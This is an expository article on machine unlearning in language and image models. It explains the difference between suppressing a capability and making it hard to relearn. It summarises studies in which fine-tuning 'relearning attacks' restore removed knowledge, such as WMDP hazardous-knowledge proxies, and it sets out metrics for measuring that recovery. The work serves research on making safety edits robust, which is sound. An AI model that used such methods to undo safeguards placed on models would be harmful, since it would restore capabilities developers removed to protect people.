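# Suppressing a capability in a neural network versus making it hard to relearn

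## The two goals and the terms needed to compare them

Language models pick up abilities during training that their developers may later want to remove, such as recalling private facts or knowledge useful for breaking into computers. Retraining a large model from scratch without the offending data usually costs too much, so researchers edit the finished model instead, which is called *unlearning*. Many of these edits lower the model's score on the unwanted task, but a little further training restores it. *Suppression* is the drop in score, regardless of what remains inside the model. *Relearning* is the recovery, and a *relearning attack* is training done to cause it, whether by a tester or a malicious user. A *capability* is what a model can do when well prompted or after light further training, which may be much more than it does by default.

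In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta language model with about eight billion parameters, on the years of twentieth-century events. It got 68.4% right before an edit with a method called RMU and 33.0% after. They then trained the edited model on four fifths of the questions, and it scored 64.3% on the remaining fifth. Knowing the year of one event hardly helps anyone guess the year of another, so the extra training cannot have taught the model the answers in the test. Most of them must have survived the edit. As a side effect, the edit also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, from 65.1% to 56.8%. Accuracy on the cybersecurity questions of WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of proxy knowledge for hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, likewise fell from 57.6% to 28.7% after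 the edit and rose to 54.6% after the extra training.

### Weights, loss and fine-tuning

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, and its *weights*, written together as $\theta$, are the numbers in that arithmetic that training adjusts. A *loss* $L(\theta)$ is a single number for how badly the network does on some set of examples. Language models mostly use cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the word that comes next. A word adds 0 to the total being averaged if the model gave it a probability of 1, and about 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 0.01.

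The *gradient* $\nabla L(\theta)$ records, for each weight, how steeply the loss rises as that weight grows. A small step the opposite way therefore lowers the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta).$$

Training repeats this step many times. The *learning rate* $\eta$ sets the length of the step. If it is too large, the step overshoots, and if it is too small, training is slow. *Fine-tuning* applies the same procedure to an already trained model, usually with far fewer examples. LoRA, a variant of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights.

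If a network had only two weights, every possible version of it would be a point on a map, and the loss would be the height of the ground at that point. *Optimization*, a Berkeley lecture by Levine, calls this surface the loss "landscape". Training moves the network downhill. Real models have billions of weights, but the picture still helps if each set of examples is given its own surface over the same map. The original Llama model is at a low point on both the surface for historical dates and the surface for everything else. A good edit moves it to a point where the dates surface is high and the other is still low. Relearning moves the model back down the dates surface, and how long that takes depends on the shape of the surface around the new point.

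### Two optimisation problems

Every unlearning method needs a *forget set* $D_f$, examples of what the model should lose, and nearly all use a *retain set* $D_r$, examples of what it should keep. Performance on everything the model is meant to keep is its *utility*. Let $L_f$ and $L_r$ be the losses on the two sets, and $\theta_0$ the original weights. Suppression in its purest form is the search for the smallest change $\delta$ that does the damage:

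$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad L_f(\theta_0+\delta)\ge c,\qquad L_r(\theta_0+\delta)\le L_r(\theta_0)+\varepsilon.$$

Here $c$ is the loss at which the model counts as failing, and $\varepsilon$ is the utility that the developer will give up.

In practice, most methods minimise a sum, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, whose first term falls as the model gets worse on the forget set. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) explains that this sum stands in for the ideal, a model retrained on the remaining data, because of the cost of retraining. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, point out that the sum is the Lagrangian of a constrained problem, so $\lambda$ sets the penalty for lost utility. The sum omits the size of the edit, but the procedure tends to keep the edit small, because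 the search starts at $\theta_0$ and there is no reason to continue once the forget score is down.

Resistance is a different problem. Let $\mathcal{A}_B$ be all the training runs that an opponent could carry out within a budget $B$ of data and computing, let $a(\theta)$ be the model that run $a$ produces from weights $\theta$, and let $S_f$ be the score on the suppressed task. The developer needs weights $\theta'$ such that

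$$\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}_B} S_f\big(a(\theta')\big)\le s,\qquad L_r(\theta')\le L_r(\theta_0)+\varepsilon,$$

with $s$ the highest score that the developer will tolerate. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, wrote down a version for facts, and it is their test that Xiao and colleagues used on the dates. They split the facts at random into a part $T$ that the attacker may see and a part $V$ held back for scoring. The best unlearning method is then

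$$U^*=\arg\min_U\ \max_{\text{Attack}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Accuracy}_V\big(\text{Attack}_T(U_{T\cup V}(\theta))\big)\big].$$

The maximization over attacks is nested inside the minimization over edits, so to score a single candidate edit, the developer must know how the best attack on it would turn out. Each attack is itself a training run of many steps, and a slightly different edit may have a different best attack. Checking suppression takes much less compute because it depends only on the height of two surfaces at one point.

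The problem must limit the attacker's budget, because an attacker with unlimited data and computing could teach the capability from scratch. Researchers set very different limits. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) allows at most 400 forget-set samples and 150 steps. Yin and colleagues gave their attacker twenty examples and LoRA, and on TOFU, a benchmark built on fictitious authors, the attacker restored much of the held-out content for all fourteen published methods they tried. No finite set of experiments can cover every run in $\mathcal{A}_B$, so a defence that withstands every attack in a paper has been tested against only a sample of those runs.

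Any training budget allows a run of zero steps, so a model that resists relearning also fails the test today. The dates experiment shows that a model can fail the test today without resisting relearning.

The difference between the two goals matters most for *open-weight models*, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses that releasing a model's weights is irreversible. Someone who wants to restore the capability can choose the data, learning rate and training budget, and the developer can't change or withdraw the copy they downloaded.

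### Four standard methods

Four unlearning methods recur in the experiments on relearning. *Gradient ascent* reverses the sign of the usual training update, so each step raises the cross-entropy loss on the forget set. The method has no built-in stopping point, and Yin and colleagues saw utility collapse within tens of steps.

*Gradient difference* minimises $-L_f+\alpha L_r$, so the model gets worse on the forget set while ordinary training on the retain set preserves its other capabilities. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives gradient ascent.

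*Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) is derived from methods that train a model on pairs of better and worse answers. It treats the forget texts as the worse answers and uses no better ones. Its gradient on a forget text is the gradient used in gradient ascent multiplied by $2\sigma\big(\beta\log(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})\big)$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function, $\beta$ is a positive constant, and $p_\theta$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the current and original models give the text. This factor starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero as the text becomes improbable, so the updates become smaller once the text is suppressed.

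*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU), which was used in the dates experiment, acts on the network's internal activations instead of its output. It pushes the activations for forget texts in chosen layers towards a random direction, while a second loss term keeps the activations for retain texts close to their original values.

All four are attempts at the suppression problem. Their formulas contain no term for what happens when somebody trains the model afterwards.

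### Refusing, not knowing, and being unable to learn

A low score can have several causes. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an edit that cut compliance with open-ended hazardous requests by 91.4% in Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model. But the model's accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.32% to 48.01%. The edited model mostly refuses open-ended requests and still has the facts, so someone who had narrowed a problem down to a few candidate answers could use it to pick the right one.

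Not knowing is a stricter condition, which Deeb and Roger define precisely. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948, but suppose it had been founded in 1949 and the training data reflected that. If an edit removes the founding year from a model, the edited weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two histories. Formally, the mutual information between the edited weights and the answer $Y$ is zero, $I(U(\theta);Y)=0$. The definition works only for facts that nobody could infer from general knowledge. For the same reason, Deeb and Roger filtered skill-based questions out of WMDP before running their test, because practicing some long divisions helps with others, so a skill that seems recovered could be newly learned.

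A network's failure to show a capability in its outputs is poor evidence that the capability is gone from its weights. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tested this on twelve unlearning methods for image classifiers. It used a sparse autoencoder to find internal features specific to the forgotten class, then steered the network with those features as it ran, without any retraining. For most methods, this restored recognition of the forgotten class at a high rate. More surprisingly, it also did so in models that had been retrained without that class from a pretrained checkpoint, because the useful features had been learned during pretraining.

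Lacking a fact is also different from being unable to learn it. A model that was never trained on the WHO's founding date can learn it from a few gradient steps on one sentence. Conversely, a developer might leave the date in the weights but arrange them so that fine-tuning is slow. Deeb and Roger warn that tests based on relearning time misjudge methods that do this.

Researchers usually define "hard to relearn" by comparing the edited model with an *oracle model*, which is trained from scratch without the unwanted data. The oracle can also learn the capability, but only as fast as a network learning something new. If the edited model learns it much faster, it has retained something that speeds up relearning. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a model can match the oracle's outputs and still relearn faster, so the comparison requires actual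 fine-tuning.

### The dispute over the word "unlearning"

*Machine unlearning* began as a term for deletion requests. Someone invokes a legal right to have their data erased, and the company then owes them a model without that data's influence. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to keep the term for this and nothing else. Let $D$ be the training data and $F$ the part to delete. Training involves chance, so retraining on $D\setminus F$ gives a probability distribution over models, $\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)$. Unlearning is exact if the edited model $\Theta'$ has the same distribution, and approximate if

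$$\text{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big)\le\tau$$

for some stated distance and tolerance.

By this standard, most of what is called unlearning in language models does not qualify. Yoon and colleagues class gradient ascent and NPO as output suppression and RMU as obfuscation. They say WMDP measures capability suppression, because its questions do not correspond to any defined portion of the training data. Making a model "forget how to make bombs" requires someone to decide how much ordinary chemistry to remove too, and no dataset settles that. When different goals share a label, people can also mistake the wrong score for success. Blanket refusal drives accuracy on the forget set towards zero, although a model retrained without the data might well answer some of the questions. Their best example is a model whose developer trained it on another company's mathematical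 reasoning traces without permission. Such a model could refuse every problem in the traces and keep all the skill it got from them.

Most work on relearning follows the criticized usage, and Lee and colleagues state it explicitly. Their forget and retain sets are curated examples of unwanted and wanted capabilities, and need not come from the training data. A method succeeds if the model does well on the retained tasks and badly on the unwanted ones, even after attempts to elicit the unwanted capability. Their oracle's training data therefore leaves out everything directly related to that capability, not just a listed set of documents.

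Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, agree that the term covers two problems but assign the names the other way round. They use *untraining* for making a model equivalent to one retrained without the listed examples. They use *unlearning* when the examples stand for a whole concept or behaviour and the target is a model that never trained on any instance of it. If a forget set contains two circles from a dataset full of circles, perfect untraining leaves the model as good at circles as before, because it can still learn the same thing from the remaining ones, whereas unlearning should remove that ability entirely. To show that the difference matters in practice, they cite experiments in which methods built for a complete list of corrupted training examples failed catastrophically when given only some of them. They acknowledge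 that their definition does not cover very general capabilities, such as detecting edges in images, because these have no natural set of examples to leave out.

Sorting methods by intention does not produce an agreed classification either. The survey *SoK* (2025) divides methods into those meant to remove knowledge and those meant to suppress it. It classifies gradient ascent as removal, whereas Yoon and colleagues classify it as suppression.

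The deletion standard is a poor fit for hazardous capabilities. If a developer deletes a thousand virology papers but keeps the textbooks, a model equivalent to one retrained without the papers may still have most of the knowledge that made the papers a concern. Yoon and colleagues accept this consequence because they consider stopping the model from answering anyway to be a matter of policy. They also accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers, provided that anyone who uses a qualifier commits to a specific guarantee and baseline. They answer the objection that nobody can retrain a frontier model for comparison by saying that a paper should then name the best available proxy or claim less.

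Retraining equivalence guarantees how fast a model relearns only under some choices of distance. If the edited weights follow the same distribution as the retrained ones, the two models relearn at the same speed. But the definition also permits a distance between behaviours, and models that behave alike may relearn at different speeds. Yoon and colleagues therefore also ask for recovery tests, in which the evaluator fine-tunes the edited model and checks whether the deleted material returns in a way that it does not for the retrained reference.

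## Models that behave alike but relearn at different speeds

The clearest evidence that a model's outputs don't determine how fast it relearns comes from an experiment by Lee and colleagues. They matched a model's outputs to an oracle's, which is the most that any edit judged by outputs could achieve.

### Matching an oracle

Lee and colleagues trained small models from scratch to control all the training data. Their original language model had about 100 million parameters and trained on two billion tokens (words or pieces of words), half English and half Korean. They then sought to remove its Korean ability. The oracle had the same architecture but trained only on English.

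They then trained two students to imitate the oracle's next-token predictions on both English and Korean text. One student started from the original model's weights and the other from random weights. The loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{oracle}}\,\|\,p_{\text{student}})=\sum_{w}p_{\text{oracle}}(w)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{oracle}}(w)}{p_{\text{student}}(w)},$$

where $w$ runs over the possible next tokens. It is zero only when the student gives every token the same probability as the oracle. It fell nearly to zero for both students, so both predicted Korean about as badly as a model that had never trained on it.

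Finally, they trained the oracle and both students on Korean for 500 steps, or about eight million tokens, which is less than 1% of the Korean in the original model's training. They tried ten learning rates, from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$, and at every fifth step recorded the best score each model had reached at any of those rates, since a real attacker could also try several. The student that started from the original weights recovered Korean quickly. The student that started from random weights was slower, at about the oracle's pace. The original weights gave the same advantage at every learning rate.

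The second setting was arithmetic, with models of about 300 million parameters. The original model trained on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, presented as equations and short word problems mixed with English text. The oracle trained for the same number of steps, with extra English in place of the multiplication and division. After the same imitation training, the models trained for 500 steps on multiplication and division. As in the first setting, the model that started from the original weights recovered these operations quickly, while the other two learned them slowly.

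The students had the same architecture, teacher and imitation data, and nearly the same outputs, so the difference in relearning speed must come from their starting weights. Imitation training alone does not make a model relearn quickly, because the student that started from random weights had the same training and relearned slowly. Exposure to Korean text does not explain the difference either, since this student processed just as much of it during imitation, paired with the oracle's poor predictions. Its slow relearning is also why copying outputs into fresh weights can serve as a remedy.

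One of the paper's authors gives a broader interpretation in the essay *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. In this view, the original training builds structure that supports many behaviours at once, and fine-tuning only has to reconnect that structure to the outputs. The author also suspects that no low-compute edit to a finished model will ever withstand a determined attacker. The oracle-matching experiment doesn't establish this, because it tests only edits made by training on outputs, and nothing in such training favours changing structure that no longer affects those outputs.

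### Why equal outputs permit unequal learning

A short calculation shows how this can happen. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, split a classifier into its *features* $\phi(x)$, the numbers that the inner layers compute from an input $x$, and a last layer $W$ that turns them into scores, $f(x)=W^\top\phi(x)$. Take two models that give identical scores, and let each make one gradient step on an example $x_i$, changing only the last layer. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores. It is the same for both models, because their scores are the same. The score on any other input $x$ then changes by

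$$\Delta f(x)=-\eta\,\big(\phi(x_i)\cdot\phi(x)\big)\,g_i .$$

Only the product $\phi(x_i)\cdot\phi(x)$ can differ between the models. It measures how much the features of the two inputs overlap, which determines how much training on one changes the score on the other. Suppose each model has a single feature, which equals 10 on the forgotten inputs in one model and 0.1 in the other. If both last layers multiply this feature by zero, both models give a score of zero. After one training step on the same forgotten input with the same learning rate, the first model's score changes 10,000 times as much as the second's.

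Dolgova and colleagues proved a general version. Let $\Phi$ be the matrix whose rows are a model's features on all the examples. If $F_i^+$ denotes a model's scores on all the examples after a step on example $i$, then

$$\sum_i\frac{\|F^{+}_{\text{retrained},i}-F^{+}_{\text{unlearned},i}\|^2}{\eta^2\|g_i\|^2}=\big\|\Phi_{\text{retrained}}\Phi_{\text{retrained}}^\top-\Phi_{\text{unlearned}}\Phi_{\text{unlearned}}^\top\big\|^2 .$$

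The two models still agree after every such step only if all the overlaps match. Testing only the models' current outputs can't show whether the overlaps match.

The proof covers a single step on the last layer, whereas a relearning attack usually takes many steps and may change every weight. Dolgova and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on a small image classifier. They used eight methods to make it unlearn a fifth of its training data, froze the features that each method produced, and trained a new last layer on the retained images plus half of the forgotten ones. Across most of the methods, larger differences from a retrained model's features went with larger differences from its final accuracy on the forgotten images. They then changed the features directly. For a method called SalUn, adding the features it lacked and removing those it should not have had brought relearning closer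 to that of the retrained model. Making the same removals but adding random features helped less. This intervention gives better evidence than the correlation does that features affect relearning, although it still concerns only the last layer.

### Forgotten images that return without being shown

Korean and multiplication are skills, so some of what looks like recovery may be new learning. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) avoided much of this ambiguity by removing individual training images instead of skills. Their models were small enough to retrain from scratch without those images, which gave them an exact reference for how a model that had never seen the images would behave.

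Siddiqui and colleagues trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. The forget set was 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. After unlearning, several methods left accuracy on these pictures at around 50%, close to that of the retrained model. They then fine-tuned each model on the retained images alone. Accuracy on the forgotten aeroplanes rose to nearly 100% for several methods, while the retrained model stayed at about 50%.

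Ordinary generalisation, which means getting new examples right by learning from similar ones, doesn't explain why the unlearned models improved on the odd aeroplanes. If the retained images had contained enough information to classify those aeroplanes, the retrained model would have improved too, since it had the same architecture and the same fine-tuning. Only the unlearned models had once trained on the odd aeroplanes, so some trace of that training must have survived the edit.

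The effect appears only with unusual images, which Siddiqui and colleagues chose using published scores of how consistently models classify each image correctly. A typical aeroplane looks like thousands of others, so the retrained model recognises it without having trained on it. Its accuracy on typical images starts close to 100%, so there is no room to see a recovery. The same is true of randomly chosen images, because most of them are typical. A model often labels an atypical image correctly only if it trained on that exact image.

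When Siddiqui and colleagues added some of the forgotten aeroplanes to the fine-tuning data, the retrained model improved slightly on the others, because even atypical aeroplanes have features in common. They therefore repeated the experiment with 500 atypical images drawn from all ten classes. This time, adding some of the forgotten images didn't help the retrained model with the other forgotten images, and its accuracy on them stayed very low, while many of the unlearned models again reached nearly 100%. The overall pattern also held for a larger network and two other image datasets.

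Fine-tuning on test images, which the model had never trained on, led to somewhat weaker recovery than fine-tuning on the retained images. Training on familiar data therefore seems to help undo the edit, perhaps by pulling the weights back towards their original values. The methods that best resisted recovery had moved the weights furthest from those values.

These results show, in an unusually clean setting, that a model can match the retrained model on the forget set and still contain the information it was supposed to lose. However, they concern memorised labels for particular pictures, and a language model's knowledge of virology isn't stored as 500 odd examples.

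### Wrappers

Before these experiments, Jain, Kirk and colleagues proposed in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023) that fine-tuning usually leaves an existing capability in place and adds a thin transformation, which they called a *wrapper*, on top of it.

Jain and colleagues trained a small model to count letters in strings, almost always the letter *a*. They then fine-tuned it to count *b*, using strings that always contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting *a* as before and adding one. Afterwards it did badly when asked to count *a*, as if it had lost the skill. The researchers looked for the neurons (rows of a weight matrix) whose removal would most reduce the loss on the old task, and set them to zero. Removing 5 to 15 neurons brought back much of the old skill and made the model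 worse at the new one. This suggests that the old skill had survived fine-tuning, since deleting a few neurons could hardly have taught the model to count.

They also trained such models to count *a* again, which they call *reverse fine-tuning*. The skill returned within 100 to 1,000 steps in the most favourable cases and after about 3,000 in the least favourable. A comparison model that had first learned to count *b* needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. The gap is modest in the least favourable case, but recovery was faster than in the comparison models even when the earlier fine-tuning had deliberately taught wrong answers to the old task.

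In a more realistic test, they used a 91-million-parameter model that wrote children's stories on request, including stories with a plot twist. One of their procedures for stopping it from writing twists removed all stories with a twist from the training data and attached requests for a twist to stories without one. They compared the resulting model with one that had never trained on stories with twists, then trained both to write them. The table gives the share of generated stories that a separate classifier judged to have a twist.

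| Model | Before | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to leave out twists | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

This anticipates the oracle-matching experiment, since both models start at 12% but one learns twists much faster. The measurement is rougher, though. Nearly all of Jain and colleagues' percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests small samples, and for another removal procedure the share fell from 88% to 50% between steps 30 and 300. Their loss curves, which don't depend on the classifier, show the same difference in speed.

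Some fine-tuning damages the old capability. Jain and colleagues also built models with Tracr, a tool that converts a short program into a network's weights. They fine-tuned one that counted *a* to count *b* instead. After fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01, they could still revive the old skill, even with very small steps, but after fine-tuning at 0.1, they could not revive it at all. The larger fine-tuning steps had distorted the computation for counting *a* instead of covering it up.

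These results don't show that a high learning rate permanently deletes capabilities. Jain and colleagues deliberately used a lower learning rate for the revival than for the fine-tuning, so they didn't try the strongest possible attack. Weights compiled from a program are also unusually sparse, and training on them is unstable. And when the new task could be solved by adding a constant to the old count, the network kept attending to *a* even after fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.1. The data matter as well as the learning rate, because fine-tuning puts little pressure on a network to destroy a computation it can reuse.

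### Reading a skill the model no longer shows

If a wrapper hides a capability, the layers underneath should still contain the information that capability uses. Researchers look for this information with a *linear probe*, a classifier that tries to predict the answer from a weighted sum of the activations at one layer.

In *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024) fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on 21 tasks, each reduced to a choice between two answers, and then trained it on randomly chosen answers. On some tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, the model's accuracy on new questions fell to chance. On others, such as science questions, it stayed high. But even where accuracy fell to chance, a probe on the model's hidden activations could distinguish right answers from wrong ones about as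 well as before.

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it might partly be learning the task itself. To account for this, Jain and colleagues trained probes on two reference models to detect plot twists. One model had trained on stories with twists and the other had not, so the second shows how well a probe can do when the model never learned the feature. After fine-tuning at the lower learning rate, probes were nearly as accurate as they were on the first reference model. At the higher rate, they lost somewhat more accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' result shows that the information remained after training on random answers, but not how much of it came from learning the tasks, because they had no comparison model that had never learned them.

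### Leftovers or related knowledge

Quick relearning doesn't prove that a suppressed capability was there all along. The edit may have removed it, and the model may have relearned it from related knowledge that remained. A model trained on English has learned a lot about how text works that should help it learn Korean, and one that can add has a head start on multiplication.

Comparing the edited model with an oracle answers this objection, because the oracle has the same related knowledge. Only the edited model's lead over the oracle is evidence that some of the capability survived the edit, and that lead can be small even when the edited model scores high. In a public discussion of their paper, Lee and colleagues pointed out that their arithmetic oracle, which had never trained on multiplication or division, reached 50% under the strongest attack. Without the oracle, a tester who saw an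 edited model reach 50% would wrongly conclude that the edit had failed.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compares two sets of texts for fine-tuning an edited language model, one with sentences built like those in the forget set and the other with sentences built like the test questions. The first set restored almost all of the lost performance in about 24 steps, and the second restored less. If the model were mainly learning how to answer the test, we would expect the second set to do at least as well. This fits the view that fine-tuning reverses the edit, but without an oracle it can't show how much of the capability remained after the edit.

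Edited models don't always relearn faster than the oracle. *UNO* (2025) compares image generators after 50 steps of relearning. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the edited models recovered 1.3 to 1.5 times as much of the forgotten attribute as the oracle did. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, every edited model recovered less than the oracle. Evidently, an edit can leave a model worse at learning something than a model that was never trained on it.

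The difference from the oracle also combines remnants of the deleted data with any other effects of retraining. Dolgova and colleagues constructed a case in which the original model relies on a shortcut that works throughout its data. The data also contain a more complicated pattern, but a small group of examples reverses it strongly enough to cancel it out overall. The oracle, retrained without that group, learns the pattern and largely ignores the shortcut. It has a feature that the original never had, so the two may relearn at different speeds for reasons unrelated to any remnant of the deleted data.

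Lee and colleagues' experiment has a related gap. The student with the original weights had been trained twice, first on the original data and then on the oracle's outputs, while the oracle and the other student had been trained only once. Extra training may make a network learn faster in general. A useful control would be a model trained first on English and a third language, then trained to match the oracle, and finally taught Korean. The image experiment doesn't need this control, because Siddiqui and colleagues recovered the forgotten labels without showing the model any of the forgotten images, and even a network that learns quickly can't learn the labels of odd pictures from data that don't contain them.

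## Measuring how cheaply a capability comes back

Researchers can fine-tune an edited model and plot its score on the suppressed task against the amount of training. Lee and colleagues compared these curves directly. To rank many edits, researchers reduce each curve to a single number. They do this in several ways, which can produce different rankings.

### Four numbers from one curve

Let $\theta'$ be the edited weights and $\theta'_t$ the weights after $t$ steps of a relearning attack. *Steps to threshold* is the number of steps needed to reach a fixed score $\tau$:

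$$N_\tau(\theta')=\min\{t : S_f(\theta'_t)\ge\tau\}.$$

If each step uses $b$ examples of about $\ell$ tokens, the attack processes $bN_\tau$ examples and $b\ell N_\tau$ tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so for a model with $P$ weights the compute is about $6Pb\ell N_\tau$. The number of *distinct* examples can be much smaller than $bN_\tau$, since someone with only twenty examples can reuse them for hundreds of steps. Undoing an edit may therefore take little data but a lot of training time, or the reverse.

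The second measure is the score $S_f(\theta'_B)$ after an attack with a fixed budget $B$. Some researchers subtract the pre-attack score to get the gain $\Delta=S_f(\theta'_B)-S_f(\theta')$.

The third is the area between the curve and full recovery. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, define it as an integral over unlimited training and compute it as a sum over $K$ steps:

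$$\mathrm{RCD}_K=\sum_{t=0}^{K}\big[\Phi(\theta'_t)-\Phi^*\big].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the error on the forget set, either the loss or one minus the accuracy, and $\Phi^*$ is the error of a model fully trained on that set. A larger area means slower recovery. For gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss, the part of the integral that the sum omits provably shrinks exponentially as $K$ grows.

The fourth measure divides the edited model's cost by the oracle's:

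$$\mathrm{AIN}=\frac{N_\tau(\theta')}{N_\tau(\theta_{\text{oracle}})}.$$

This is the *Anamnesis Index*, which *CovarNav* (2023) credits to Chundawat and colleagues. The threshold $\tau$ is set within a small margin of the original model's accuracy. According to the survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a value much below 1 suggests that information remains in the model. *CovarNav* treats 1 as ideal and values well above 1 as a fault, because they suggest the model has changed so much that an observer could detect the unlearning. That makes sense for a deletion request, but a developer who wants tamper resistance, meaning a safeguard that survives further training, would welcome a value of 10.

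An invented example shows how the measures can conflict. Suppose the original model scores 65%, and two edits and an oracle all score 25% before fine-tuning:

| Steps (invented data) | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 | 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A | 25% | 50% | 55% | 57% | 58% | 59% | 60% | 61% |
| Edit B | 25% | 26% | 28% | 40% | 61% | 64% | 65% | 65% |
| Oracle | 25% | 27% | 30% | 36% | 44% | 52% | 57% | 60% |

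Edit A looks more resistant than edit B by the number of steps needed to reach 60%, which is 120 for A and 80 for B. Their ratios to the oracle, 0.86 and 0.57, give the same order. After 40 steps, however, A has recovered to 55% and B only to 28%, so B looks more resistant. B also looks more resistant by area, since its shortfalls from 65% at the eight checks add up to 146 points, compared with 95 for A. The ranking therefore depends on how many steps an attacker can run and what score they need. Publishing the whole curve lets readers compare the edits at whichever step limit or threshold they care about.

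### Holding some facts back

The number of retraining steps is hard to interpret without a baseline, and pretraining a second large language model to serve as an oracle is rarely practical. Deeb and Roger instead retrain the edited model on some of the forgotten facts, $T$, and score it on the others, $V$.

The facts are independent, so training on $T$ can't teach the model the answers in $V$. But the edit suppressed both sets in the same way, so training that reverses the suppression of $T$ will often reverse it for $V$ too. Independence also allows a longer attack, since adding examples doesn't risk revealing test answers as it does in an ordinary relearning test.

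In the experiments, $T$ held 628 facts and $V$ held 157. The edits used plain sentences, while the retraining and scoring used multiple-choice questions, so an edit couldn't succeed just by disrupting one format. For each attack, Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, retrained for six passes through $T$, and kept the best result. To check that the facts were independent, they invented birthdays for made-up people and retrained a model that had never seen them. It scored at most 31.2% on $V$, where guessing gives 25%. Some of that excess may come from choosing the best of many runs.

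They summarised the results with a recovery rate:

$$\text{Recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the edited model after retraining on }T}{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the original model after retraining on }T}.$$

The recovery rate is the edited model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. Retraining both models cancels out any benefit from practising the question format. In a 2024 study, the rate was at least 88% for every method tested on facts from pretraining, counting only edits that reduced accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%. However, even a model that guesses among four options has a recovery rate of 38% if the original model scores 65%.

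The rate was much lower for the invented birthdays, which the researchers had to teach the model by fine-tuning before testing unlearning. It stayed below 35% for gradient difference and for training on random wrong answers, but was still high for RMU. Tests that use fictitious facts taught by fine-tuning, such as TOFU, may therefore make some edits look more robust than they would be on knowledge from pretraining.

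A low score on $V$ doesn't prove removal. If an edit hid each fact in a different part of the network, recovering the facts in $T$ might not recover those in $V$. Deeb and Roger tested a related case by training a model to hide certain birthdays while still giving others. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35%, and retraining on $T$ quickly raised it to 83%. The attack therefore worked against fairly selective hiding, at least in an artificial setting. Like their definition of removal, it applies to facts but not skills.

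By 2026, some edits did far better on this test. Xiao and colleagues compared RMU with a combination of three techniques: MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU. The combination keeps the edit away from the directions in which the model's activations vary most. The table shows accuracy on $V$ before and after retraining on $T$, and the MMLU score before retraining. The original model scored 65.1% on MMLU.

| Facts | Original | RMU | RMU's MMLU | Combination | Combination's MMLU |
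|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% → 54.6% | 52.8% | 25.9% → 31.6% | 64.7% |
| WMDP biology | 64.0% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 45.5% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 64.5% |
| Years of events | 68.4% | 33.0% → 64.3% | 56.8% | 25.9% → 30.9% | 63.8% |

With the combination, accuracy stays within seven points of chance after the attack, and the model loses little general knowledge. So the 88% figure describes the methods of 2024, not unlearning in general. Either most of the tested facts are gone, or the edit hides them in a way that retraining on $T$ doesn't reverse. This test can't distinguish between the two.

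In the same experiments, the gain during the attack and the final score rank two edits differently. On the years dataset, RMU with CIR and MCU gained only 2.0 points, against 5.0 for the combination in the table, but it ended higher, at 33.7% against 30.9%, because it had started higher. Ranking by the gain alone favours an edit that suppressed less before the attack.

Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, used a looser version of the test on 18 concepts, including Harry Potter and the Second World War. They fine-tuned each edited model on a few paragraphs about the concept and then asked questions about it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct recovered to 70–76% after earlier methods and to 35% after an edit that also changed the token embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the model's input. The models may have learned some of the answers from the paragraphs, which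 could have raised the higher figures. This is less likely to explain the gap between the methods, since every model had the same kind of fine-tuning.

### Forget data, retain data and unrelated data

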